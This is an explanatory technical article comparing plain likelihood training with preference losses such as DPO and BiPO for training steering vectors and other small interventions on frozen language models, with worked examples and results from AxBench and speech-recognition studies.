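# Preference losses and plain likelihood training for steering a language model with frozen weights

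## What is trained when the model's weights stay fixed

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Steering a model means changing a chosen aspect of its output, such as its tone, its honesty or the subjects it brings up. A developer can steer by rewriting the prompt or by fine-tuning, which means further training the model's own parameters, called weights. Other methods leave the weights frozen and train a small addition to the model's computation, called an intervention, which can be as small as a single vector. The developer can switch the intervention off, run it at half strength or swap it for another without changing the model's weights.

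What an intervention learns depends on the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Plain likelihood training makes examples of the wanted behaviour more probable. Preference losses, such as the widely known Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), use pairs of responses and widen the gap in probability between the wanted response and the unwanted one. Both are routine for models with billions of trainable weights, but the choice between them may matter differently when only a few thousand numbers are trained.

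### The log-likelihood of a response

A model writes one token at a time, and each token's probability depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written. The probability of a whole response is the product of these probabilities. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners add up logarithms instead. For a prompt x and a response y of three tokens, the log-likelihood is

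log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂).

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the response consists of "Canberra", a full stop, and a marker that ends the response. The model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The last is low because the model might well have gone on to mention Sydney. The probability of the whole response is the product, 0.1. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39, and they sum to −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1. If an intervention raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.9, the sum rises to −1.71 and the probability of the response to 0.18.

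Log-likelihoods are never positive, and values nearer zero mean likelier responses. Long responses usually have lower values than short ones because nearly every extra token adds a negative term, so some losses divide by the number of tokens (here −2.30 / 3, or −0.77 per token). A single unlikely token can also outweigh all the others. A token with a probability of 0.001 contributes −6.9, three times as much as the entire Canberra response.

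A model can be trained on a response it did not write. The trainer feeds in the finished text, computes the model's probability for each token given the ones before it, and adds up the logarithms. This sum is the text's log-likelihood, and training can raise it even if the model would almost never produce the text.

### Four interventions and their sizes

The counts below are for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with just over two billion parameters. The model passes each token through a stack of layers. After every layer, the token has an activation, written h, which is a list of numbers for the next layer to process. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the length of that list as about 2,000 for models of this size, and the counts use this rounded figure.

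A steering vector v is a list of the same length. The intervention adds it to the activation at one layer:

h becomes h + αv.

The number α is the steering factor. The shift αv is the same for every token and every prompt. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works* that adding this shift amounts to changing the layer's bias, the constant that a layer adds to its output regardless of its input.

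A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, changes the output of one of the model's weight matrices. The frozen matrix W turns an input x into xW, and the adapter adds a term scaled by α, so the output becomes xW + αxAB. The matrix A reduces x to r numbers, where r is the rank, and B expands them to full length. With a rank of 4 and a square W of width 2,000, A and B together hold 16,000 numbers, compared with four million in W. The added term depends on x, so the adapter can change the output one way for a question about history and another way for a request for code.

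Low-rank representation finetuning (LoReFT) goes back to editing activations:

h becomes h + α(hP + b − hR)Rᵀ.

The r columns of R are perpendicular directions in activation space. hR gives the activation's current coordinates along those directions, and hP + b gives the new ones. Rᵀ maps the difference back to activation space, where it is added to the activation. At α = 1, the new coordinates replace the old ones, and the part of the activation outside those r directions doesn't change.

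A soft prompt adds k trainable vectors to the model's input and does not modify the inner layers. The vectors go before the prompt as if they were the embeddings (input vectors) of k extra words, but they need not match any real word. The formula for a soft prompt has no α, so there is no obvious way to adjust its strength.

| Intervention | Formula | Trainable numbers at width 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
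| Steering vector, one layer | h + αv | 2,000 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | xW + αxAB | 16,000 per square matrix; 64,000 for one in each of four layers |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | h + α(hP + b − hR)Rᵀ | 16,004 per layer; 64,016 in four layers |
| Soft prompt, 10 vectors | s₁, …, s₁₀, then the prompt | 20,000 |

The ranks and the four layers follow *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which tests the steering vector, LoRA and LoReFT but not soft prompts. Its steering vector also has one extra bias parameter. Even the largest entry is about 0.003% of the model's parameters.

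The interventions differ in where they act as well as in size. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the steering vector acts on every token in the prompt and the response. Their LoReFT acts on only the first five and last five prompt tokens, and it affects the response through later tokens' attention to those positions.

All of these interventions are trained the same way. The trainer computes the loss with the intervention switched on, propagates the gradient back through the frozen layers, and updates only the added parameters. A steering vector v is tightly constrained because its gradient sums contributions from every position in every training response, and the single resulting direction has to work at all of those positions.

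### The steering factor, and a vector that needs no loss

At α = 0, the frozen model is unchanged. A negative α pushes the activations in the opposite direction, which developers use to suppress a behaviour. The size of α means little by itself because only the product αv is added to the activations. For example, a factor of 2 on a vector of length 25 has the same effect as a factor of 50 on a vector of length 1 in the same direction. Wu and colleagues try factors from 2 to 50 for steering vectors in the Gemma-2 models, from 20 to 400 in the newer Gemma-3 models, and from 0.2 to 5 for LoRA and LoReFT. They also vary the factor during training, which earlier work had not done.

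Some steering vectors are computed without training. The difference-in-means vector, or DiffMean, is the frozen model's average activation over texts with the wanted concept minus its average over texts without it. If activations had only two coordinates, with averages of (3, 1) and (1, 1), the vector would be (2, 0). This calculation doesn't minimise any loss on the model's output. Its weakness is that it measures how activations differ while the model processes the two kinds of text, without testing whether adding that difference makes the model write the wanted kind. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark behind many of the comparisons between steering losses, includes DiffMean as a baseline.

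### One wanted response, or a chosen and a rejected one

AxBench tests whether a method can make a model work a given concept into answers to unrelated questions. The concepts, such as "terms related to online gambling and casinos", are short, automatically written descriptions of features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many separate features. Each concept has 144 training examples. Half pair an instruction with a response that contains the concept, and the other half pair different instructions with ordinary responses. Plain likelihood training needs only the first half, because it uses just a prompt and a wanted response.

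A preference loss needs two responses to the same prompt, and the original benchmark had no such pairs. In their later paper, Wu and colleagues took the 72 instructions that already had a response with the concept and generated an ordinary response to each, which gave 72 pairs per concept. Training aims to make one response in each pair, called the chosen response, more likely relative to the other, called the rejected response.

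In one of these pairs, the instruction asks for some of the minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, George R. R. Martin's fantasy series, and the concept is online gambling. The chosen response is a prose paragraph that names four houses and gives each a casino comparison, likening one to a careful hand at a table game and another to a slot machine paying out. The rejected response only lists ten houses with their seats.

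"Chosen" means only that the response shows the behaviour the steering is meant to produce, and most readers would call the rejected response the better answer. The two responses also differ in ways unrelated to gambling. One is flowing prose with four names and the other is a list with ten, and a loss that compares them can train the steering on any of these differences. As Wu and colleagues note, the frozen model usually gives the chosen response a much lower log-likelihood than the rejected one, because the question gives no reason to mention roulette.

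Other pairs are more closely matched. Xu and colleagues give the example of a request for a short restaurant review, where one answer praises the food and service and the other criticizes both. Both are sensible reviews that differ in little except sentiment. To measure how much more likely a model is to write one answer than the other, they subtract one answer's log-likelihood from the other's. If the praise has a log-likelihood of −40 and the complaint −43, the difference, or margin, is 3, and the model is about twenty times as likely to write the praise as the complaint. Values of −140 and −143 give the same margin, although both reviews are then far less likely.

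### How AxBench scores a steered model

Log-likelihoods describe texts that somebody else has written. AxBench instead scores what the steered model writes by itself. A second language model acts as judge and gives each response three marks of 0, 1 or 2: one for how well it incorporates the concept, one for how well it follows the instruction, and one for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three,

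3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which counts as zero as soon as any mark is zero. Some invented marks for the question about minor houses show the effect:

| Response | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent talk of casinos that names no house | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Plain list of houses, no gambling | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
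| Gambling prose that names a few houses | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Middling in every respect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The response that talks about casinos but ignores the question scores zero under the harmonic mean, the same as a model with no steering. An ordinary average would rank it above the response that is middling on every measure. If the factor is too small, responses tend to fail on the concept, and if it is too large, they tend to fail on the instruction or fluency, so the best value usually lies in between.

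The best factor also differs between vectors, and AxBench searches for it separately for each concept. For each concept, Wu and colleagues draw ten instructions not used in training and have the steered model answer each one at 14 different factors, producing 140 responses. They pick the factor with the highest score on five of the instructions and report the score at that factor on the other five. Without this split, taking the best of 14 noisy averages would inflate the scores of every method, especially those with the most erratic results. Bao and colleagues object to the search because it takes a lot of computation, must be repeated for every vector, and gives results that are sensitive to small changes in the factor. A steering score therefore describes a vector at a strength tuned for it, and applying one fixed factor to all concepts could well produce lower scores.

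A response with no zero among its marks scores at least 1, so averages below 1 reveal a minimum rate of outright failure. On Gemma-2-2B, with concepts and interventions from layer 10, DiffMean scores 0.297. At least 70 per cent of its responses must therefore have failed completely on the concept, the instruction or the fluency. Simply prompting the model to include the concept scores 0.698, which still implies failure in at least 30 per cent. (The later paper lists DiffMean under the language-modelling objective, though two averages involve no such loss.)

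Wu and colleagues ran their main experiments with a single random seed, and when they repeated runs of one configuration, the best scores differed by up to 0.05. A gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between two losses is therefore weak evidence that one is better, at least when it is measured on few concepts. Wu and colleagues also suspect that the judge favours long answers, because training without the end-of-response marker raised the scores.

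Scores on different model families are not directly comparable either. The Gemma-2 models can write up to 128 tokens per answer and the Gemma-3 models up to 768, and longer answers scored higher for almost every model that Wu and colleagues prompted at several lengths. For mathematics concepts, the original benchmark took its training instructions from mathematics datasets but tested on general requests, which hurts trained interventions but does not affect prompting. Wu and colleagues changed the training data to correct this mismatch only for the Gemma-3 models.

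## Plain likelihood training on the wanted response

For a prompt x and a wanted response y, the loss for a steering vector v is the response's log-likelihood with the vector switched on and the sign reversed:

L(v) = −[log p(y₁ | x; v) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁; v) + …].

Some versions average the loss over the tokens instead of summing it, as the appendix to *DeepSeekMath* (2024) does for ordinary fine-tuning. With a sum, a 200-token response has roughly ten times the influence of a 20-token one. Averaging gives the two about equal influence by weighting each token of the short response ten times as much as a token of the long one.

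### How surprising tokens dominate the gradient

Before each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ), so the log-probability of the wanted token y is z_y − log Σₖ exp(zₖ). Its derivative is 1 − p_y with respect to the wanted token's logit and −pⱼ with respect to the logit of any other token j. Training therefore pushes the wanted token's logit up in proportion to how far its probability is below 1, and pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to that token's current probability.

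For response token t, let eₜ be the list of these derivatives. The vector v affects token t's logits through every earlier position where the developer adds it. If Jₜₛ is the matrix of derivatives of those logits with respect to the activation at position s, the chain rule gives

∇ᵥ log p(y | x) = α Σₜ Σₛ Jₜₛᵀ eₜ,

where t runs over the response tokens and s over the positions before t. When the model already gives a token a probability of 0.99, the largest entry in eₜ is 0.01, and the token adds almost nothing to the sum. At a probability of 0.001 the largest entry is 0.999, about a hundred times as much. (J matters too, so an expected token can still count if its logits are unusually sensitive to the activations.) Below 0.001 the push hardly grows any further. A one-in-a-million token pulls no harder than a one-in-a-thousand token, but it goes on pulling for longer.

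In the Canberra example, the three tokens' probabilities fall short of 1 by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.75. The end-of-response token accounts for more than half of the total. If all three sets of logits are about equally sensitive to v, the first update pushes v more towards ending the response than towards naming the right city.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trains vectors that make a base model, which has learned only to continue text, reason like a "thinking" model, which has been trained to write out long chains of reasoning. The base model processes the thinking model's text, and the loss covers only the surprising tokens, where the base model's top choice differs from what the thinking model wrote. Even with this filter, results varied enough between runs that each pair of models needed three sets of vectors from different random seeds.

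Difference-in-means, unlike likelihood training, gives every example equal weight. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) computes it from N pairs of answers, each with a weight of 1/N, however likely the model found the answer. A commenter on Alex Turner's forum post about the method, *Steering Llama 2 with Contrastive Activation Additions*, pointed out that fine-tuning doesn't weight examples equally. The commenter imagined one wanted answer with a probability of 0.8 and another with 0.2, and tentatively suggested counting the less likely one four times to even things out. By the softmax derivative, though, likelihood training pushes each answer in proportion to one minus its probability. It already pushes the less likely answer four times as hard (0.8 against 0.2), so equal weights would require counting the more likely answer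 four times instead.

The two methods can also produce different vectors that have the same effect. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trains vectors to make a codename such as "City 12345" stand for London. The model's average activation for London minus its activation for the codename also works well as a vector in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity to it, so they pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Training runs with different seeds also produced vectors with appreciably low similarity to each other, so evidently more than one direction can achieve a good loss value.

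### Vectors trained on a single text

The early demonstrations were much less ambitious than changing a model's behaviour. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) trained one vector per sentence to make a frozen GPT-2 with 117 million parameters reproduce that sentence. They started each vector from random numbers, adjusted it to maximise the sentence's log-likelihood, and then had the model generate text from only a start token and the vector. The sentences came from film dialogue, classic books, news and Wikipedia. They measured recovery with BLEU-4, which compares runs of up to four words and reaches 100 for a perfect copy.

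A vector added at every position in layer 6 of 12 scored 100, and adding it only at the first position scored 99.8. But the same procedure scored only 34 at the embedding layer and under 7 just before the output. Vectors with half the model's 768 dimensions scored 83. For 63 of 64 book sentences, all eight random starts recovered the sentence exactly.

Subramani and colleagues found that sentences with shuffled words were harder to recover than normal ones, and random tokens were harder still, so the vectors must rely partly on what GPT-2 has learned about English. Without these controls, each vector could in principle have been a plain copy of its text. They calculate that a vector's 768 numbers take up 1,536 bytes at 16-bit precision, while a text of 128 words needs about 900.

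Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested the limit of the same idea with a trained vector placed before the text, as in a soft prompt. With one such vector, Llama-3.1-8B predicted up to 1,568 tokens of a book with at least 99 per cent accuracy when given the correct preceding tokens. For random words the limit fell to 792 tokens. However, the vector removed a similar amount of uncertainty in both cases, about 4,870 bits for the book and 4,540 for the random words. Predictable text has less uncertainty per token to remove, so one vector can cover more tokens of it.

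For steering, this is more of a warning than a success. A vector trained on one example can bring the loss close to zero by storing that example, so a low loss doesn't show that it has learned a general behaviour. Subramani and colleagues got some general behaviour from their vectors through a second step. They averaged the vectors of 100 positive restaurant reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added a scaled version of the difference to the vector of a new sentence. With a scaling factor of 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "very tasty". In the other direction, the same factor turned a sentence about excellent taste into repetitive text about bitter taste, and a fluent complaint required a factor of 2. The contrast between good and bad reviews came from the subtraction, because the likelihood loss had trained each vector on only one sentence.

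### Making a base model answer as an assistant

Memorising becomes harder when many examples share one set of vectors. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such an experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base, a model not trained as an assistant. The author trained one vector for each of the model's 36 layers, or three per layer in some runs, which makes 92,000 or 276,000 numbers in total. Each run used between 100 and 20,000 conversations from a public fine-tuning dataset, and minimised the ordinary language-modelling loss plus a penalty on large vectors.

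Two of the eleven runs produced gibberish. In the best run, the frozen model answered questions, followed instructions and referred to itself as an AI assistant. On 25 short tasks, a judge model scored it close to the officially tuned version of the same model. The author warns that these scores don't fully match their own impression from using the vectors, and a home-made test of 25 tasks can't support fine distinctions. Still, a base model doesn't reliably behave this way by default, so the vectors clearly had a broad effect on its behavior.

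The vectors' main weakness was that the model often failed to stop after its answer and wrote the user's next message as well. With one of the better runs, at a factor of 1.5, a conversation typically lasted six to eight exchanges before this happened. Vectors trained on 20,000 conversations were worse at stopping than some trained on 1,250.

The gradient may explain this. The author computed the loss on the user's messages as well as the assistant's, and suspects that the vectors used too much of their capacity on the user's messages. Users' questions are hard to predict, so the gap between 1 and the probability of each token in them is large, and these tokens strongly affect a vector that is meant to learn how an assistant talks. Memory limits also restricted training to 256 tokens at a time, so the loss probably didn't cover the endings of many longer answers. The author plans to try the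 simple fix of leaving the user's messages out of the loss.

The vectors picked up other traces of the dataset. At about three times normal strength, they tended to make the model answer in Spanish, which nobody had asked for. A likelihood loss rewards any shift that makes the training text more probable, whether or not it is part of the behaviour the developer wants.

### Speech recognition, where the transcript is the only target

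Some tasks offer no obvious response to reject. A recording has one correct transcript but many wrong ones, so *SALSA* (Yegorova, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) trains on correct transcripts alone. Its models join a speech encoder, which turns audio into activations, to a language model that writes the text. The method adds one trained vector at each encoder layer and rescales the result to the activation's original length, so only the direction changes. Computing vectors by subtracting activations would have required matched recordings, which are scarce, and the results would be noisy because voices differ in so many ways.

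The table shows percentage error rates for Qwen2-Audio, a model with about seven billion parameters. The rates for the steered model are averages over five random samples of training data.

| Speech | No steering | 500 transcripts | 2,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children repeating sentences (RSR) | 28.6 | 18.9 | 15.8 |
| Children reading and talking (OGI) | 20.5 | 14.7 | 12.1 |
| Children talking to a science tutor (MyST) | 30.5 | 24.9 | 38.7 |
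| Mixed Mandarin and English (SEAME, first test set) | 88.5 | 52.9 | 47.0 |
| Russian | 87.5 | 26.8 | 24.7 |

The Russian result is the most striking, and 200 transcripts were already enough to reduce the error rate to 28.3. Both halves of the model had been trained separately on Russian, and Yegorova and colleagues think the vectors mainly had to connect the two halves. For Twi, a Ghanaian language that neither half had been trained on, 200 transcripts only reduced it from 108 to 88 (extra words count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100).

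More data made Qwen2-Audio's results worse on the science-tutor recordings. Yegorova and colleagues suggest that one set of vectors can't serve such varied speakers, and that additional recordings pull it in inconsistent directions. That can't be the whole explanation, because a second model, Granite-Speech, improved on the same recordings, from 27.1 to 24.6 and then 24.1. The Qwen2-Audio results at 2,000 transcripts also varied widely between samples.

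SALSA is only indirect evidence about steering what a language model says. When Yegorova and colleagues put the vectors into the language model instead of the encoder, the improvement on the sentence-repetition recordings was modest and soon levelled off.

A follow-up compares trained vectors with difference-in-means, a comparison SALSA lacks. In *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR*, Herron, Colagrande and colleagues (2026) used smart-speaker commands from 1,038 people. For HuBERT-large, one of their three models, trained vectors cut the share of wrong characters from 5.84 to 4.14 per cent with one set for all speakers, and to 3.50 per cent with a separate set for each group of similar-sounding speakers. Vectors made by subtracting average activations barely helped any model, even though Herron and colleagues picked the best layer and strength for them. Subtraction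 had worked in earlier research where speakers read the same texts, but without that matching, the two averages differ in more than the voice.

Herron and colleagues also found that the likelihood loss on held-out recordings kept falling after the error rate had levelled off or begun to rise. SALSA had shown a similar pattern. This may be partly because raising a correct token's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss without changing the transcript. Both groups used the error rate rather than the loss to decide which vectors to keep or when to stop. Likelihood is probably a less reliable guide for tone or honesty than for transcription, where one answer is exactly right.

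### Does the missing rejected response matter?

Critics of plain likelihood training point out that its formula doesn't include the unwanted response. They infer that the vector will learn whatever the wanted responses have in common, including any format, length or topic that the unwanted responses also have. They also argue that a single vector is too small to separate those features from the wanted difference.

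Plain likelihood training has no term that penalizes the unwanted response as a whole, but it does push down individual tokens that compete with the wanted ones. Suppose a restaurant review has reached "The food was", and the model gives "superb" a probability of 0.4 and "awful" 0.3. Training on a review that continues with "superb" raises the logit of "superb" by an amount proportional to 0.6 (1 − 0.4) and lowers the logit of "awful" by an amount proportional to 0.3. This makes the complaint less likely at the token where the two reviews diverge. The loss doesn't act on the rest of the complaint, because every later training token follows "superb". If the steered model writes "awful" anyway, it continues from a context that training never covered.

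Shared features end up in the vector mainly when the frozen model gives them low probability. Two reviews may both be short English paragraphs about food, but an instruction-tuned model already gives those features high probability, so they contribute little. If every training response opens with an odd phrase or is unusually short, the vector will pick that up too. A preference loss would largely cancel such a quirk when both responses in a pair have it, though it can still pick up accidental differences, such as the prose and the list in the minor-houses pair. When the rejected response is roughly what the frozen model would have written, the two losses reward much the same change.

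The objection is strongest for long responses that are nearly identical. Suppose a 100-token review has five tokens of praise, each with a probability of 0.3, and 95 other tokens, each with a probability of 0.6. The gaps between these probabilities and 1 add up to 3.5 for the praise and 38 for everything else, so only about 8 per cent of the initial push concerns sentiment. Over many reviews, the pushes towards incidental topics, such as soup in one review and parking in another, will partly cancel, while the pushes towards praise will build up. With a few dozen examples the cancellation may be far from complete, and quirks that recur in every review won't cancel at all.

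Turner's forum post reports an experiment with pairs that differ in a single letter, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Each question offered answers A and B, one of them sycophantic (telling the user what they wanted to hear). Turner argues that once fine-tuning has brought the wanted letter's probability p close to 1, the data provide no further training signal, whereas subtracting activations still gives a difference between the two answers. The softmax derivative supports the first claim, since 1 − p goes to zero. In the test, the researchers fine-tuned only layer 15 of Llama 2 on the wanted letters. The fine-tuned models chose correctly on over 95 per cent of new questions of the same kind, but the difference vector changed free-form answers more.

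Commenters objected that this held only for increasing sycophancy. Both methods had reduced it to about zero, so that result couldn't show which was better. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out the rejected answer. When A and B are the only plausible tokens, raising the probability of one lowers the other's, so the likelihood loss already acts on both. Fine-tuning also changed the weights of an entire layer, so the experiment didn't compare two ways of finding a single vector.

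One vector per layer can hold more than the objection about its size implies. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, compared such vectors with LoRA adapters on 17 tasks and 18 models. The vectors reached an average accuracy of 0.746 and the adapters 0.745, up from 0.620 for the unmodified models, although on one typical model the adapter had over 200 times as many parameters. When the researchers isolated the part of the trained adapters' change that was the same for every input, it kept 85 per cent of the gain on these tasks, and a vector can also supply this constant shift. The study compared interventions rather than losses, so it can't show that a given loss will find the right shift.

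Plain likelihood training loses little by not having a rejected response when the target is far from the model's default. Nearly every informative token in a Russian transcript was improbable for Qwen2-Audio before training, and an answer that brings casinos into a question about noble houses is similarly improbable. The surprising tokens are then mostly the ones that carry the wanted behaviour, so the gradient concentrates on them without a second response for contrast. Wu and colleagues trained the same vector with both kinds of loss on AxBench, but none of these experiments did.

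## DPO for steering: the frozen model as its own reference

DPO comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns by trial and error to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) replaced the last two stages with a single loss on the pairs, which they used to train all of a model's weights. Steering researchers later used the same loss to train just one vector, and part of its justification no longer applies in that case.

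### From a reward to a loss

Let p be the model in training and p₀ the reference model, which stays as it was before training. A reward r(x, y) scores response y to prompt x. The aim is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β E[log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)],

where both averages run over responses that p writes. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as p moves away from p₀. The positive number β sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, the model could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers or drift into text on which the reward model is inaccurate.

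The best possible model has a simple form:

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of p₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. For each prompt, the aim divided by β equals log Z(x) minus the KL divergence of p from p*. Training can't change log Z(x), so the aim is highest when the divergence is zero. This happens when p equals p*, so p* is optimal.

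Suppose a model can write only two restaurant reviews, praise with probability 0.2 and a complaint with probability 0.8, and the reward is 1 for praise and 0 for the complaint. A smaller β gives the reward more weight relative to the model's original probabilities, so the optimal probability of praise rises from 0.40 at β = 1 to 0.65 at β = 0.5 and 0.9998 at β = 0.1.

Computing Z(x) is hopeless for real text because the sum covers every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues get rid of it by solving the formula for the reward:

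r(x, y) = β[log p*(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

They then use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard description of how people make comparisons. It gives the probability that someone prefers the chosen response y⁺ to the rejected response y⁻ as σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) turns any number into a probability. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so the subtraction removes it, and only log-likelihoods remain. Define the margin

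m = [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p₀(y⁺ | x)] − [log p(y⁻ | x) − log p₀(y⁻ | x)].

The DPO loss for one pair is then

L = −log σ(βm).

Before training, p equals p₀, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, for every pair. This holds even when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, because the loss depends only on how much training changes the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. The loss also falls when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected response's log-probability drops more.

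### What the gradient and β do

The gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β σ(−βm) [∇log p(y⁺ | x) − ∇log p(y⁻ | x)].

The bracketed term is the gradient of plain likelihood training on the chosen response minus the same gradient for the rejected response. The factor σ(−βm) weights the whole pair. It starts at one half, rises above that if training makes the margin m negative, and shrinks towards zero as m grows.

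| Margin m | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 0.05 | almost 0 |

So β determines how large a pair's margin must become before the pair stops influencing training. At β = 1 the weight is nearly zero once the margin reaches 3, while at β = 0.1, the usual choice in steering, the margin must reach about 30. (The β at the front also scales the gradient, but optimisers such as AdamW largely cancel a constant factor.) In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a version without the weight could make the model's output degenerate.

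After "The food was" in the review, plain likelihood training pushes the logit of "superb" up by 0.6 and that of "awful" down by 0.3. By contrast, when the rejected review continues with "awful", the bracket in the DPO gradient is exactly +1 for "superb", −1 for "awful" and 0 for every other token. These values don't depend on the two words' probabilities, so an already likely word gets the same push as an unlikely one, and only the weight σ(−βm) eventually stops it.

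Until the two responses diverge, they have the same tokens in the same context, so their gradients cancel. After that, the contexts differ and the gradients may not cancel, which is how accidental differences between the responses get into the vector.

### One model, switched on and off

DPO on a model's full weights normally needs two models, the one in training and an untouched copy. A frozen model with a steering vector v can serve as both, since it is p with the vector on and p₀ with it off. The trainer runs each response through the model both ways and subtracts the log-probabilities. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, this saves the 140 gigabytes that a second copy would occupy.

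The log-likelihoods with the vector switched off never change, so they need to be computed only once. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026), which trains vectors to imitate individual tutors, stores them before training starts. The model before tuning can also serve as the reference for other interventions. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) uses it this way to train LoRA adapters with DPO at β = 0.1, and controls steering strength through the number of training steps instead of a steering factor.

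The DPO loss can be applied to steering unchanged, but it loses its guarantee of optimality. The proof that p* is optimal assumes that p can be any probability distribution over responses. A vector of 4,096 numbers can produce only a small fraction of those distributions, and p* will almost never be among them. The loss is still a sensible way to separate the preferred response from the rejected one in each pair.

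The KL penalty also constrains the model much less in DPO. In the original objective, it covers everything the model might write. The DPO loss contains only two responses per prompt, and β limits the model's movement only by letting the gradient shrink once the gap between their log-probabilities has grown enough relative to the frozen model. A vector that acts on every token could damage the model's answers to unrelated questions without affecting the loss.

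### BiPO: training both directions of a vector

The best-known use of DPO for steering is bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), from Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*. They wanted to fix a fault in difference-in-means vectors computed from multiple-choice answers. One question, for example, asks whether to secretly keep buried gold or report it to the authorities. When they appended the letter for keeping the gold and applied the wealth-seeking vector, Llama-2-7b-chat still went on to write that it could not recommend claiming the wealth. The activation at the answer letter evidently didn't represent wealth-seeking behavior, so they trained on the probability of complete responses instead. This reasoning supports training on the model's output in general, which includes plain likelihood training.

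Their second idea is to train for negative steering factors as well, so that subtracting a power-seeking vector makes the model avoid power. Let Δ⁺(u) be the change in the chosen response's log-likelihood when the trainer adds u to the activations, and Δ⁻(u) the same change for the rejected response. The BiPO loss for one pair is

L(v) = −log σ(dβ[Δ⁺(dv) − Δ⁻(dv)]),

where d is 1 or −1 with equal probability. When d = 1, this is ordinary DPO. When d = −1, the trainer subtracts the vector and swaps the two responses, so the loss falls when −v favours the response that v should suppress. The algorithm is short:

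1. Set v to zero.
2. Draw a small batch of pairs, and draw d once for the batch.
3. Compute each response's log-likelihood with dv added and with nothing added.
4. Average the loss over the batch and update v with AdamW.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

For Llama-2-7b-chat, Cao and colleagues train 4,096 numbers at layer 15 with β = 0.1 and four pairs per batch. Twenty passes through the wealth-seeking data take about 17 minutes on one A100 GPU.

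A short calculation shows how much the random sign can change. Let M(u) = Δ⁺(u) − Δ⁻(u). For a small vector, M(v) is roughly g·v + ½vᵀHv, where g is the gradient of M at zero and H is its matrix of second derivatives. Inserting the sign gives

dM(dv) ≈ g·v + (d/2)vᵀHv,

because d² = 1. The first term is identical in both directions. Only the curvature term differs, and it measures how unevenly the model responds to adding and subtracting the vector. BiPO therefore penalises lopsided vectors, and where the response is nearly linear it is almost the same loss as DPO.

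Cao and colleagues tested the random sign on two personas. GPT-4 scored the steered answers from 1 (the opposite behaviour) to 4 (the target behaviour):

| Persona and loss | Factor −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking, one direction | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.67 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Power-seeking, both directions | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.67 | 2.38 | 2.88 |
| Wealth-seeking, one direction | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.46 | 1.83 | 2.50 |
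| Wealth-seeking, both directions | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.89 | 2.59 |

Ordinary DPO trains only on adding the vector, but subtracting it still steers the model in the opposite direction. Training in both directions widens the steering range slightly at each end.

### BiPO against difference-in-means

Cao and colleagues' main experiments use Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with smaller checks on Gemma-7b-it and Llama-2-13b-chat. The persona questions come from a public collection by Anthropic, and each has one answer that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. They compare BiPO with the multiple-choice difference vector and a variant that computes the difference from free-form text. The table gives BiPO's scores on Llama-2-7b-chat, again on a scale from 1 to 4.

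| Behaviour | Training examples | Test questions | Factor −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 642 | 200 | 1.20 | 1.67 | 2.38 |
| Wealth-seeking | 623 | 200 | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.89 |
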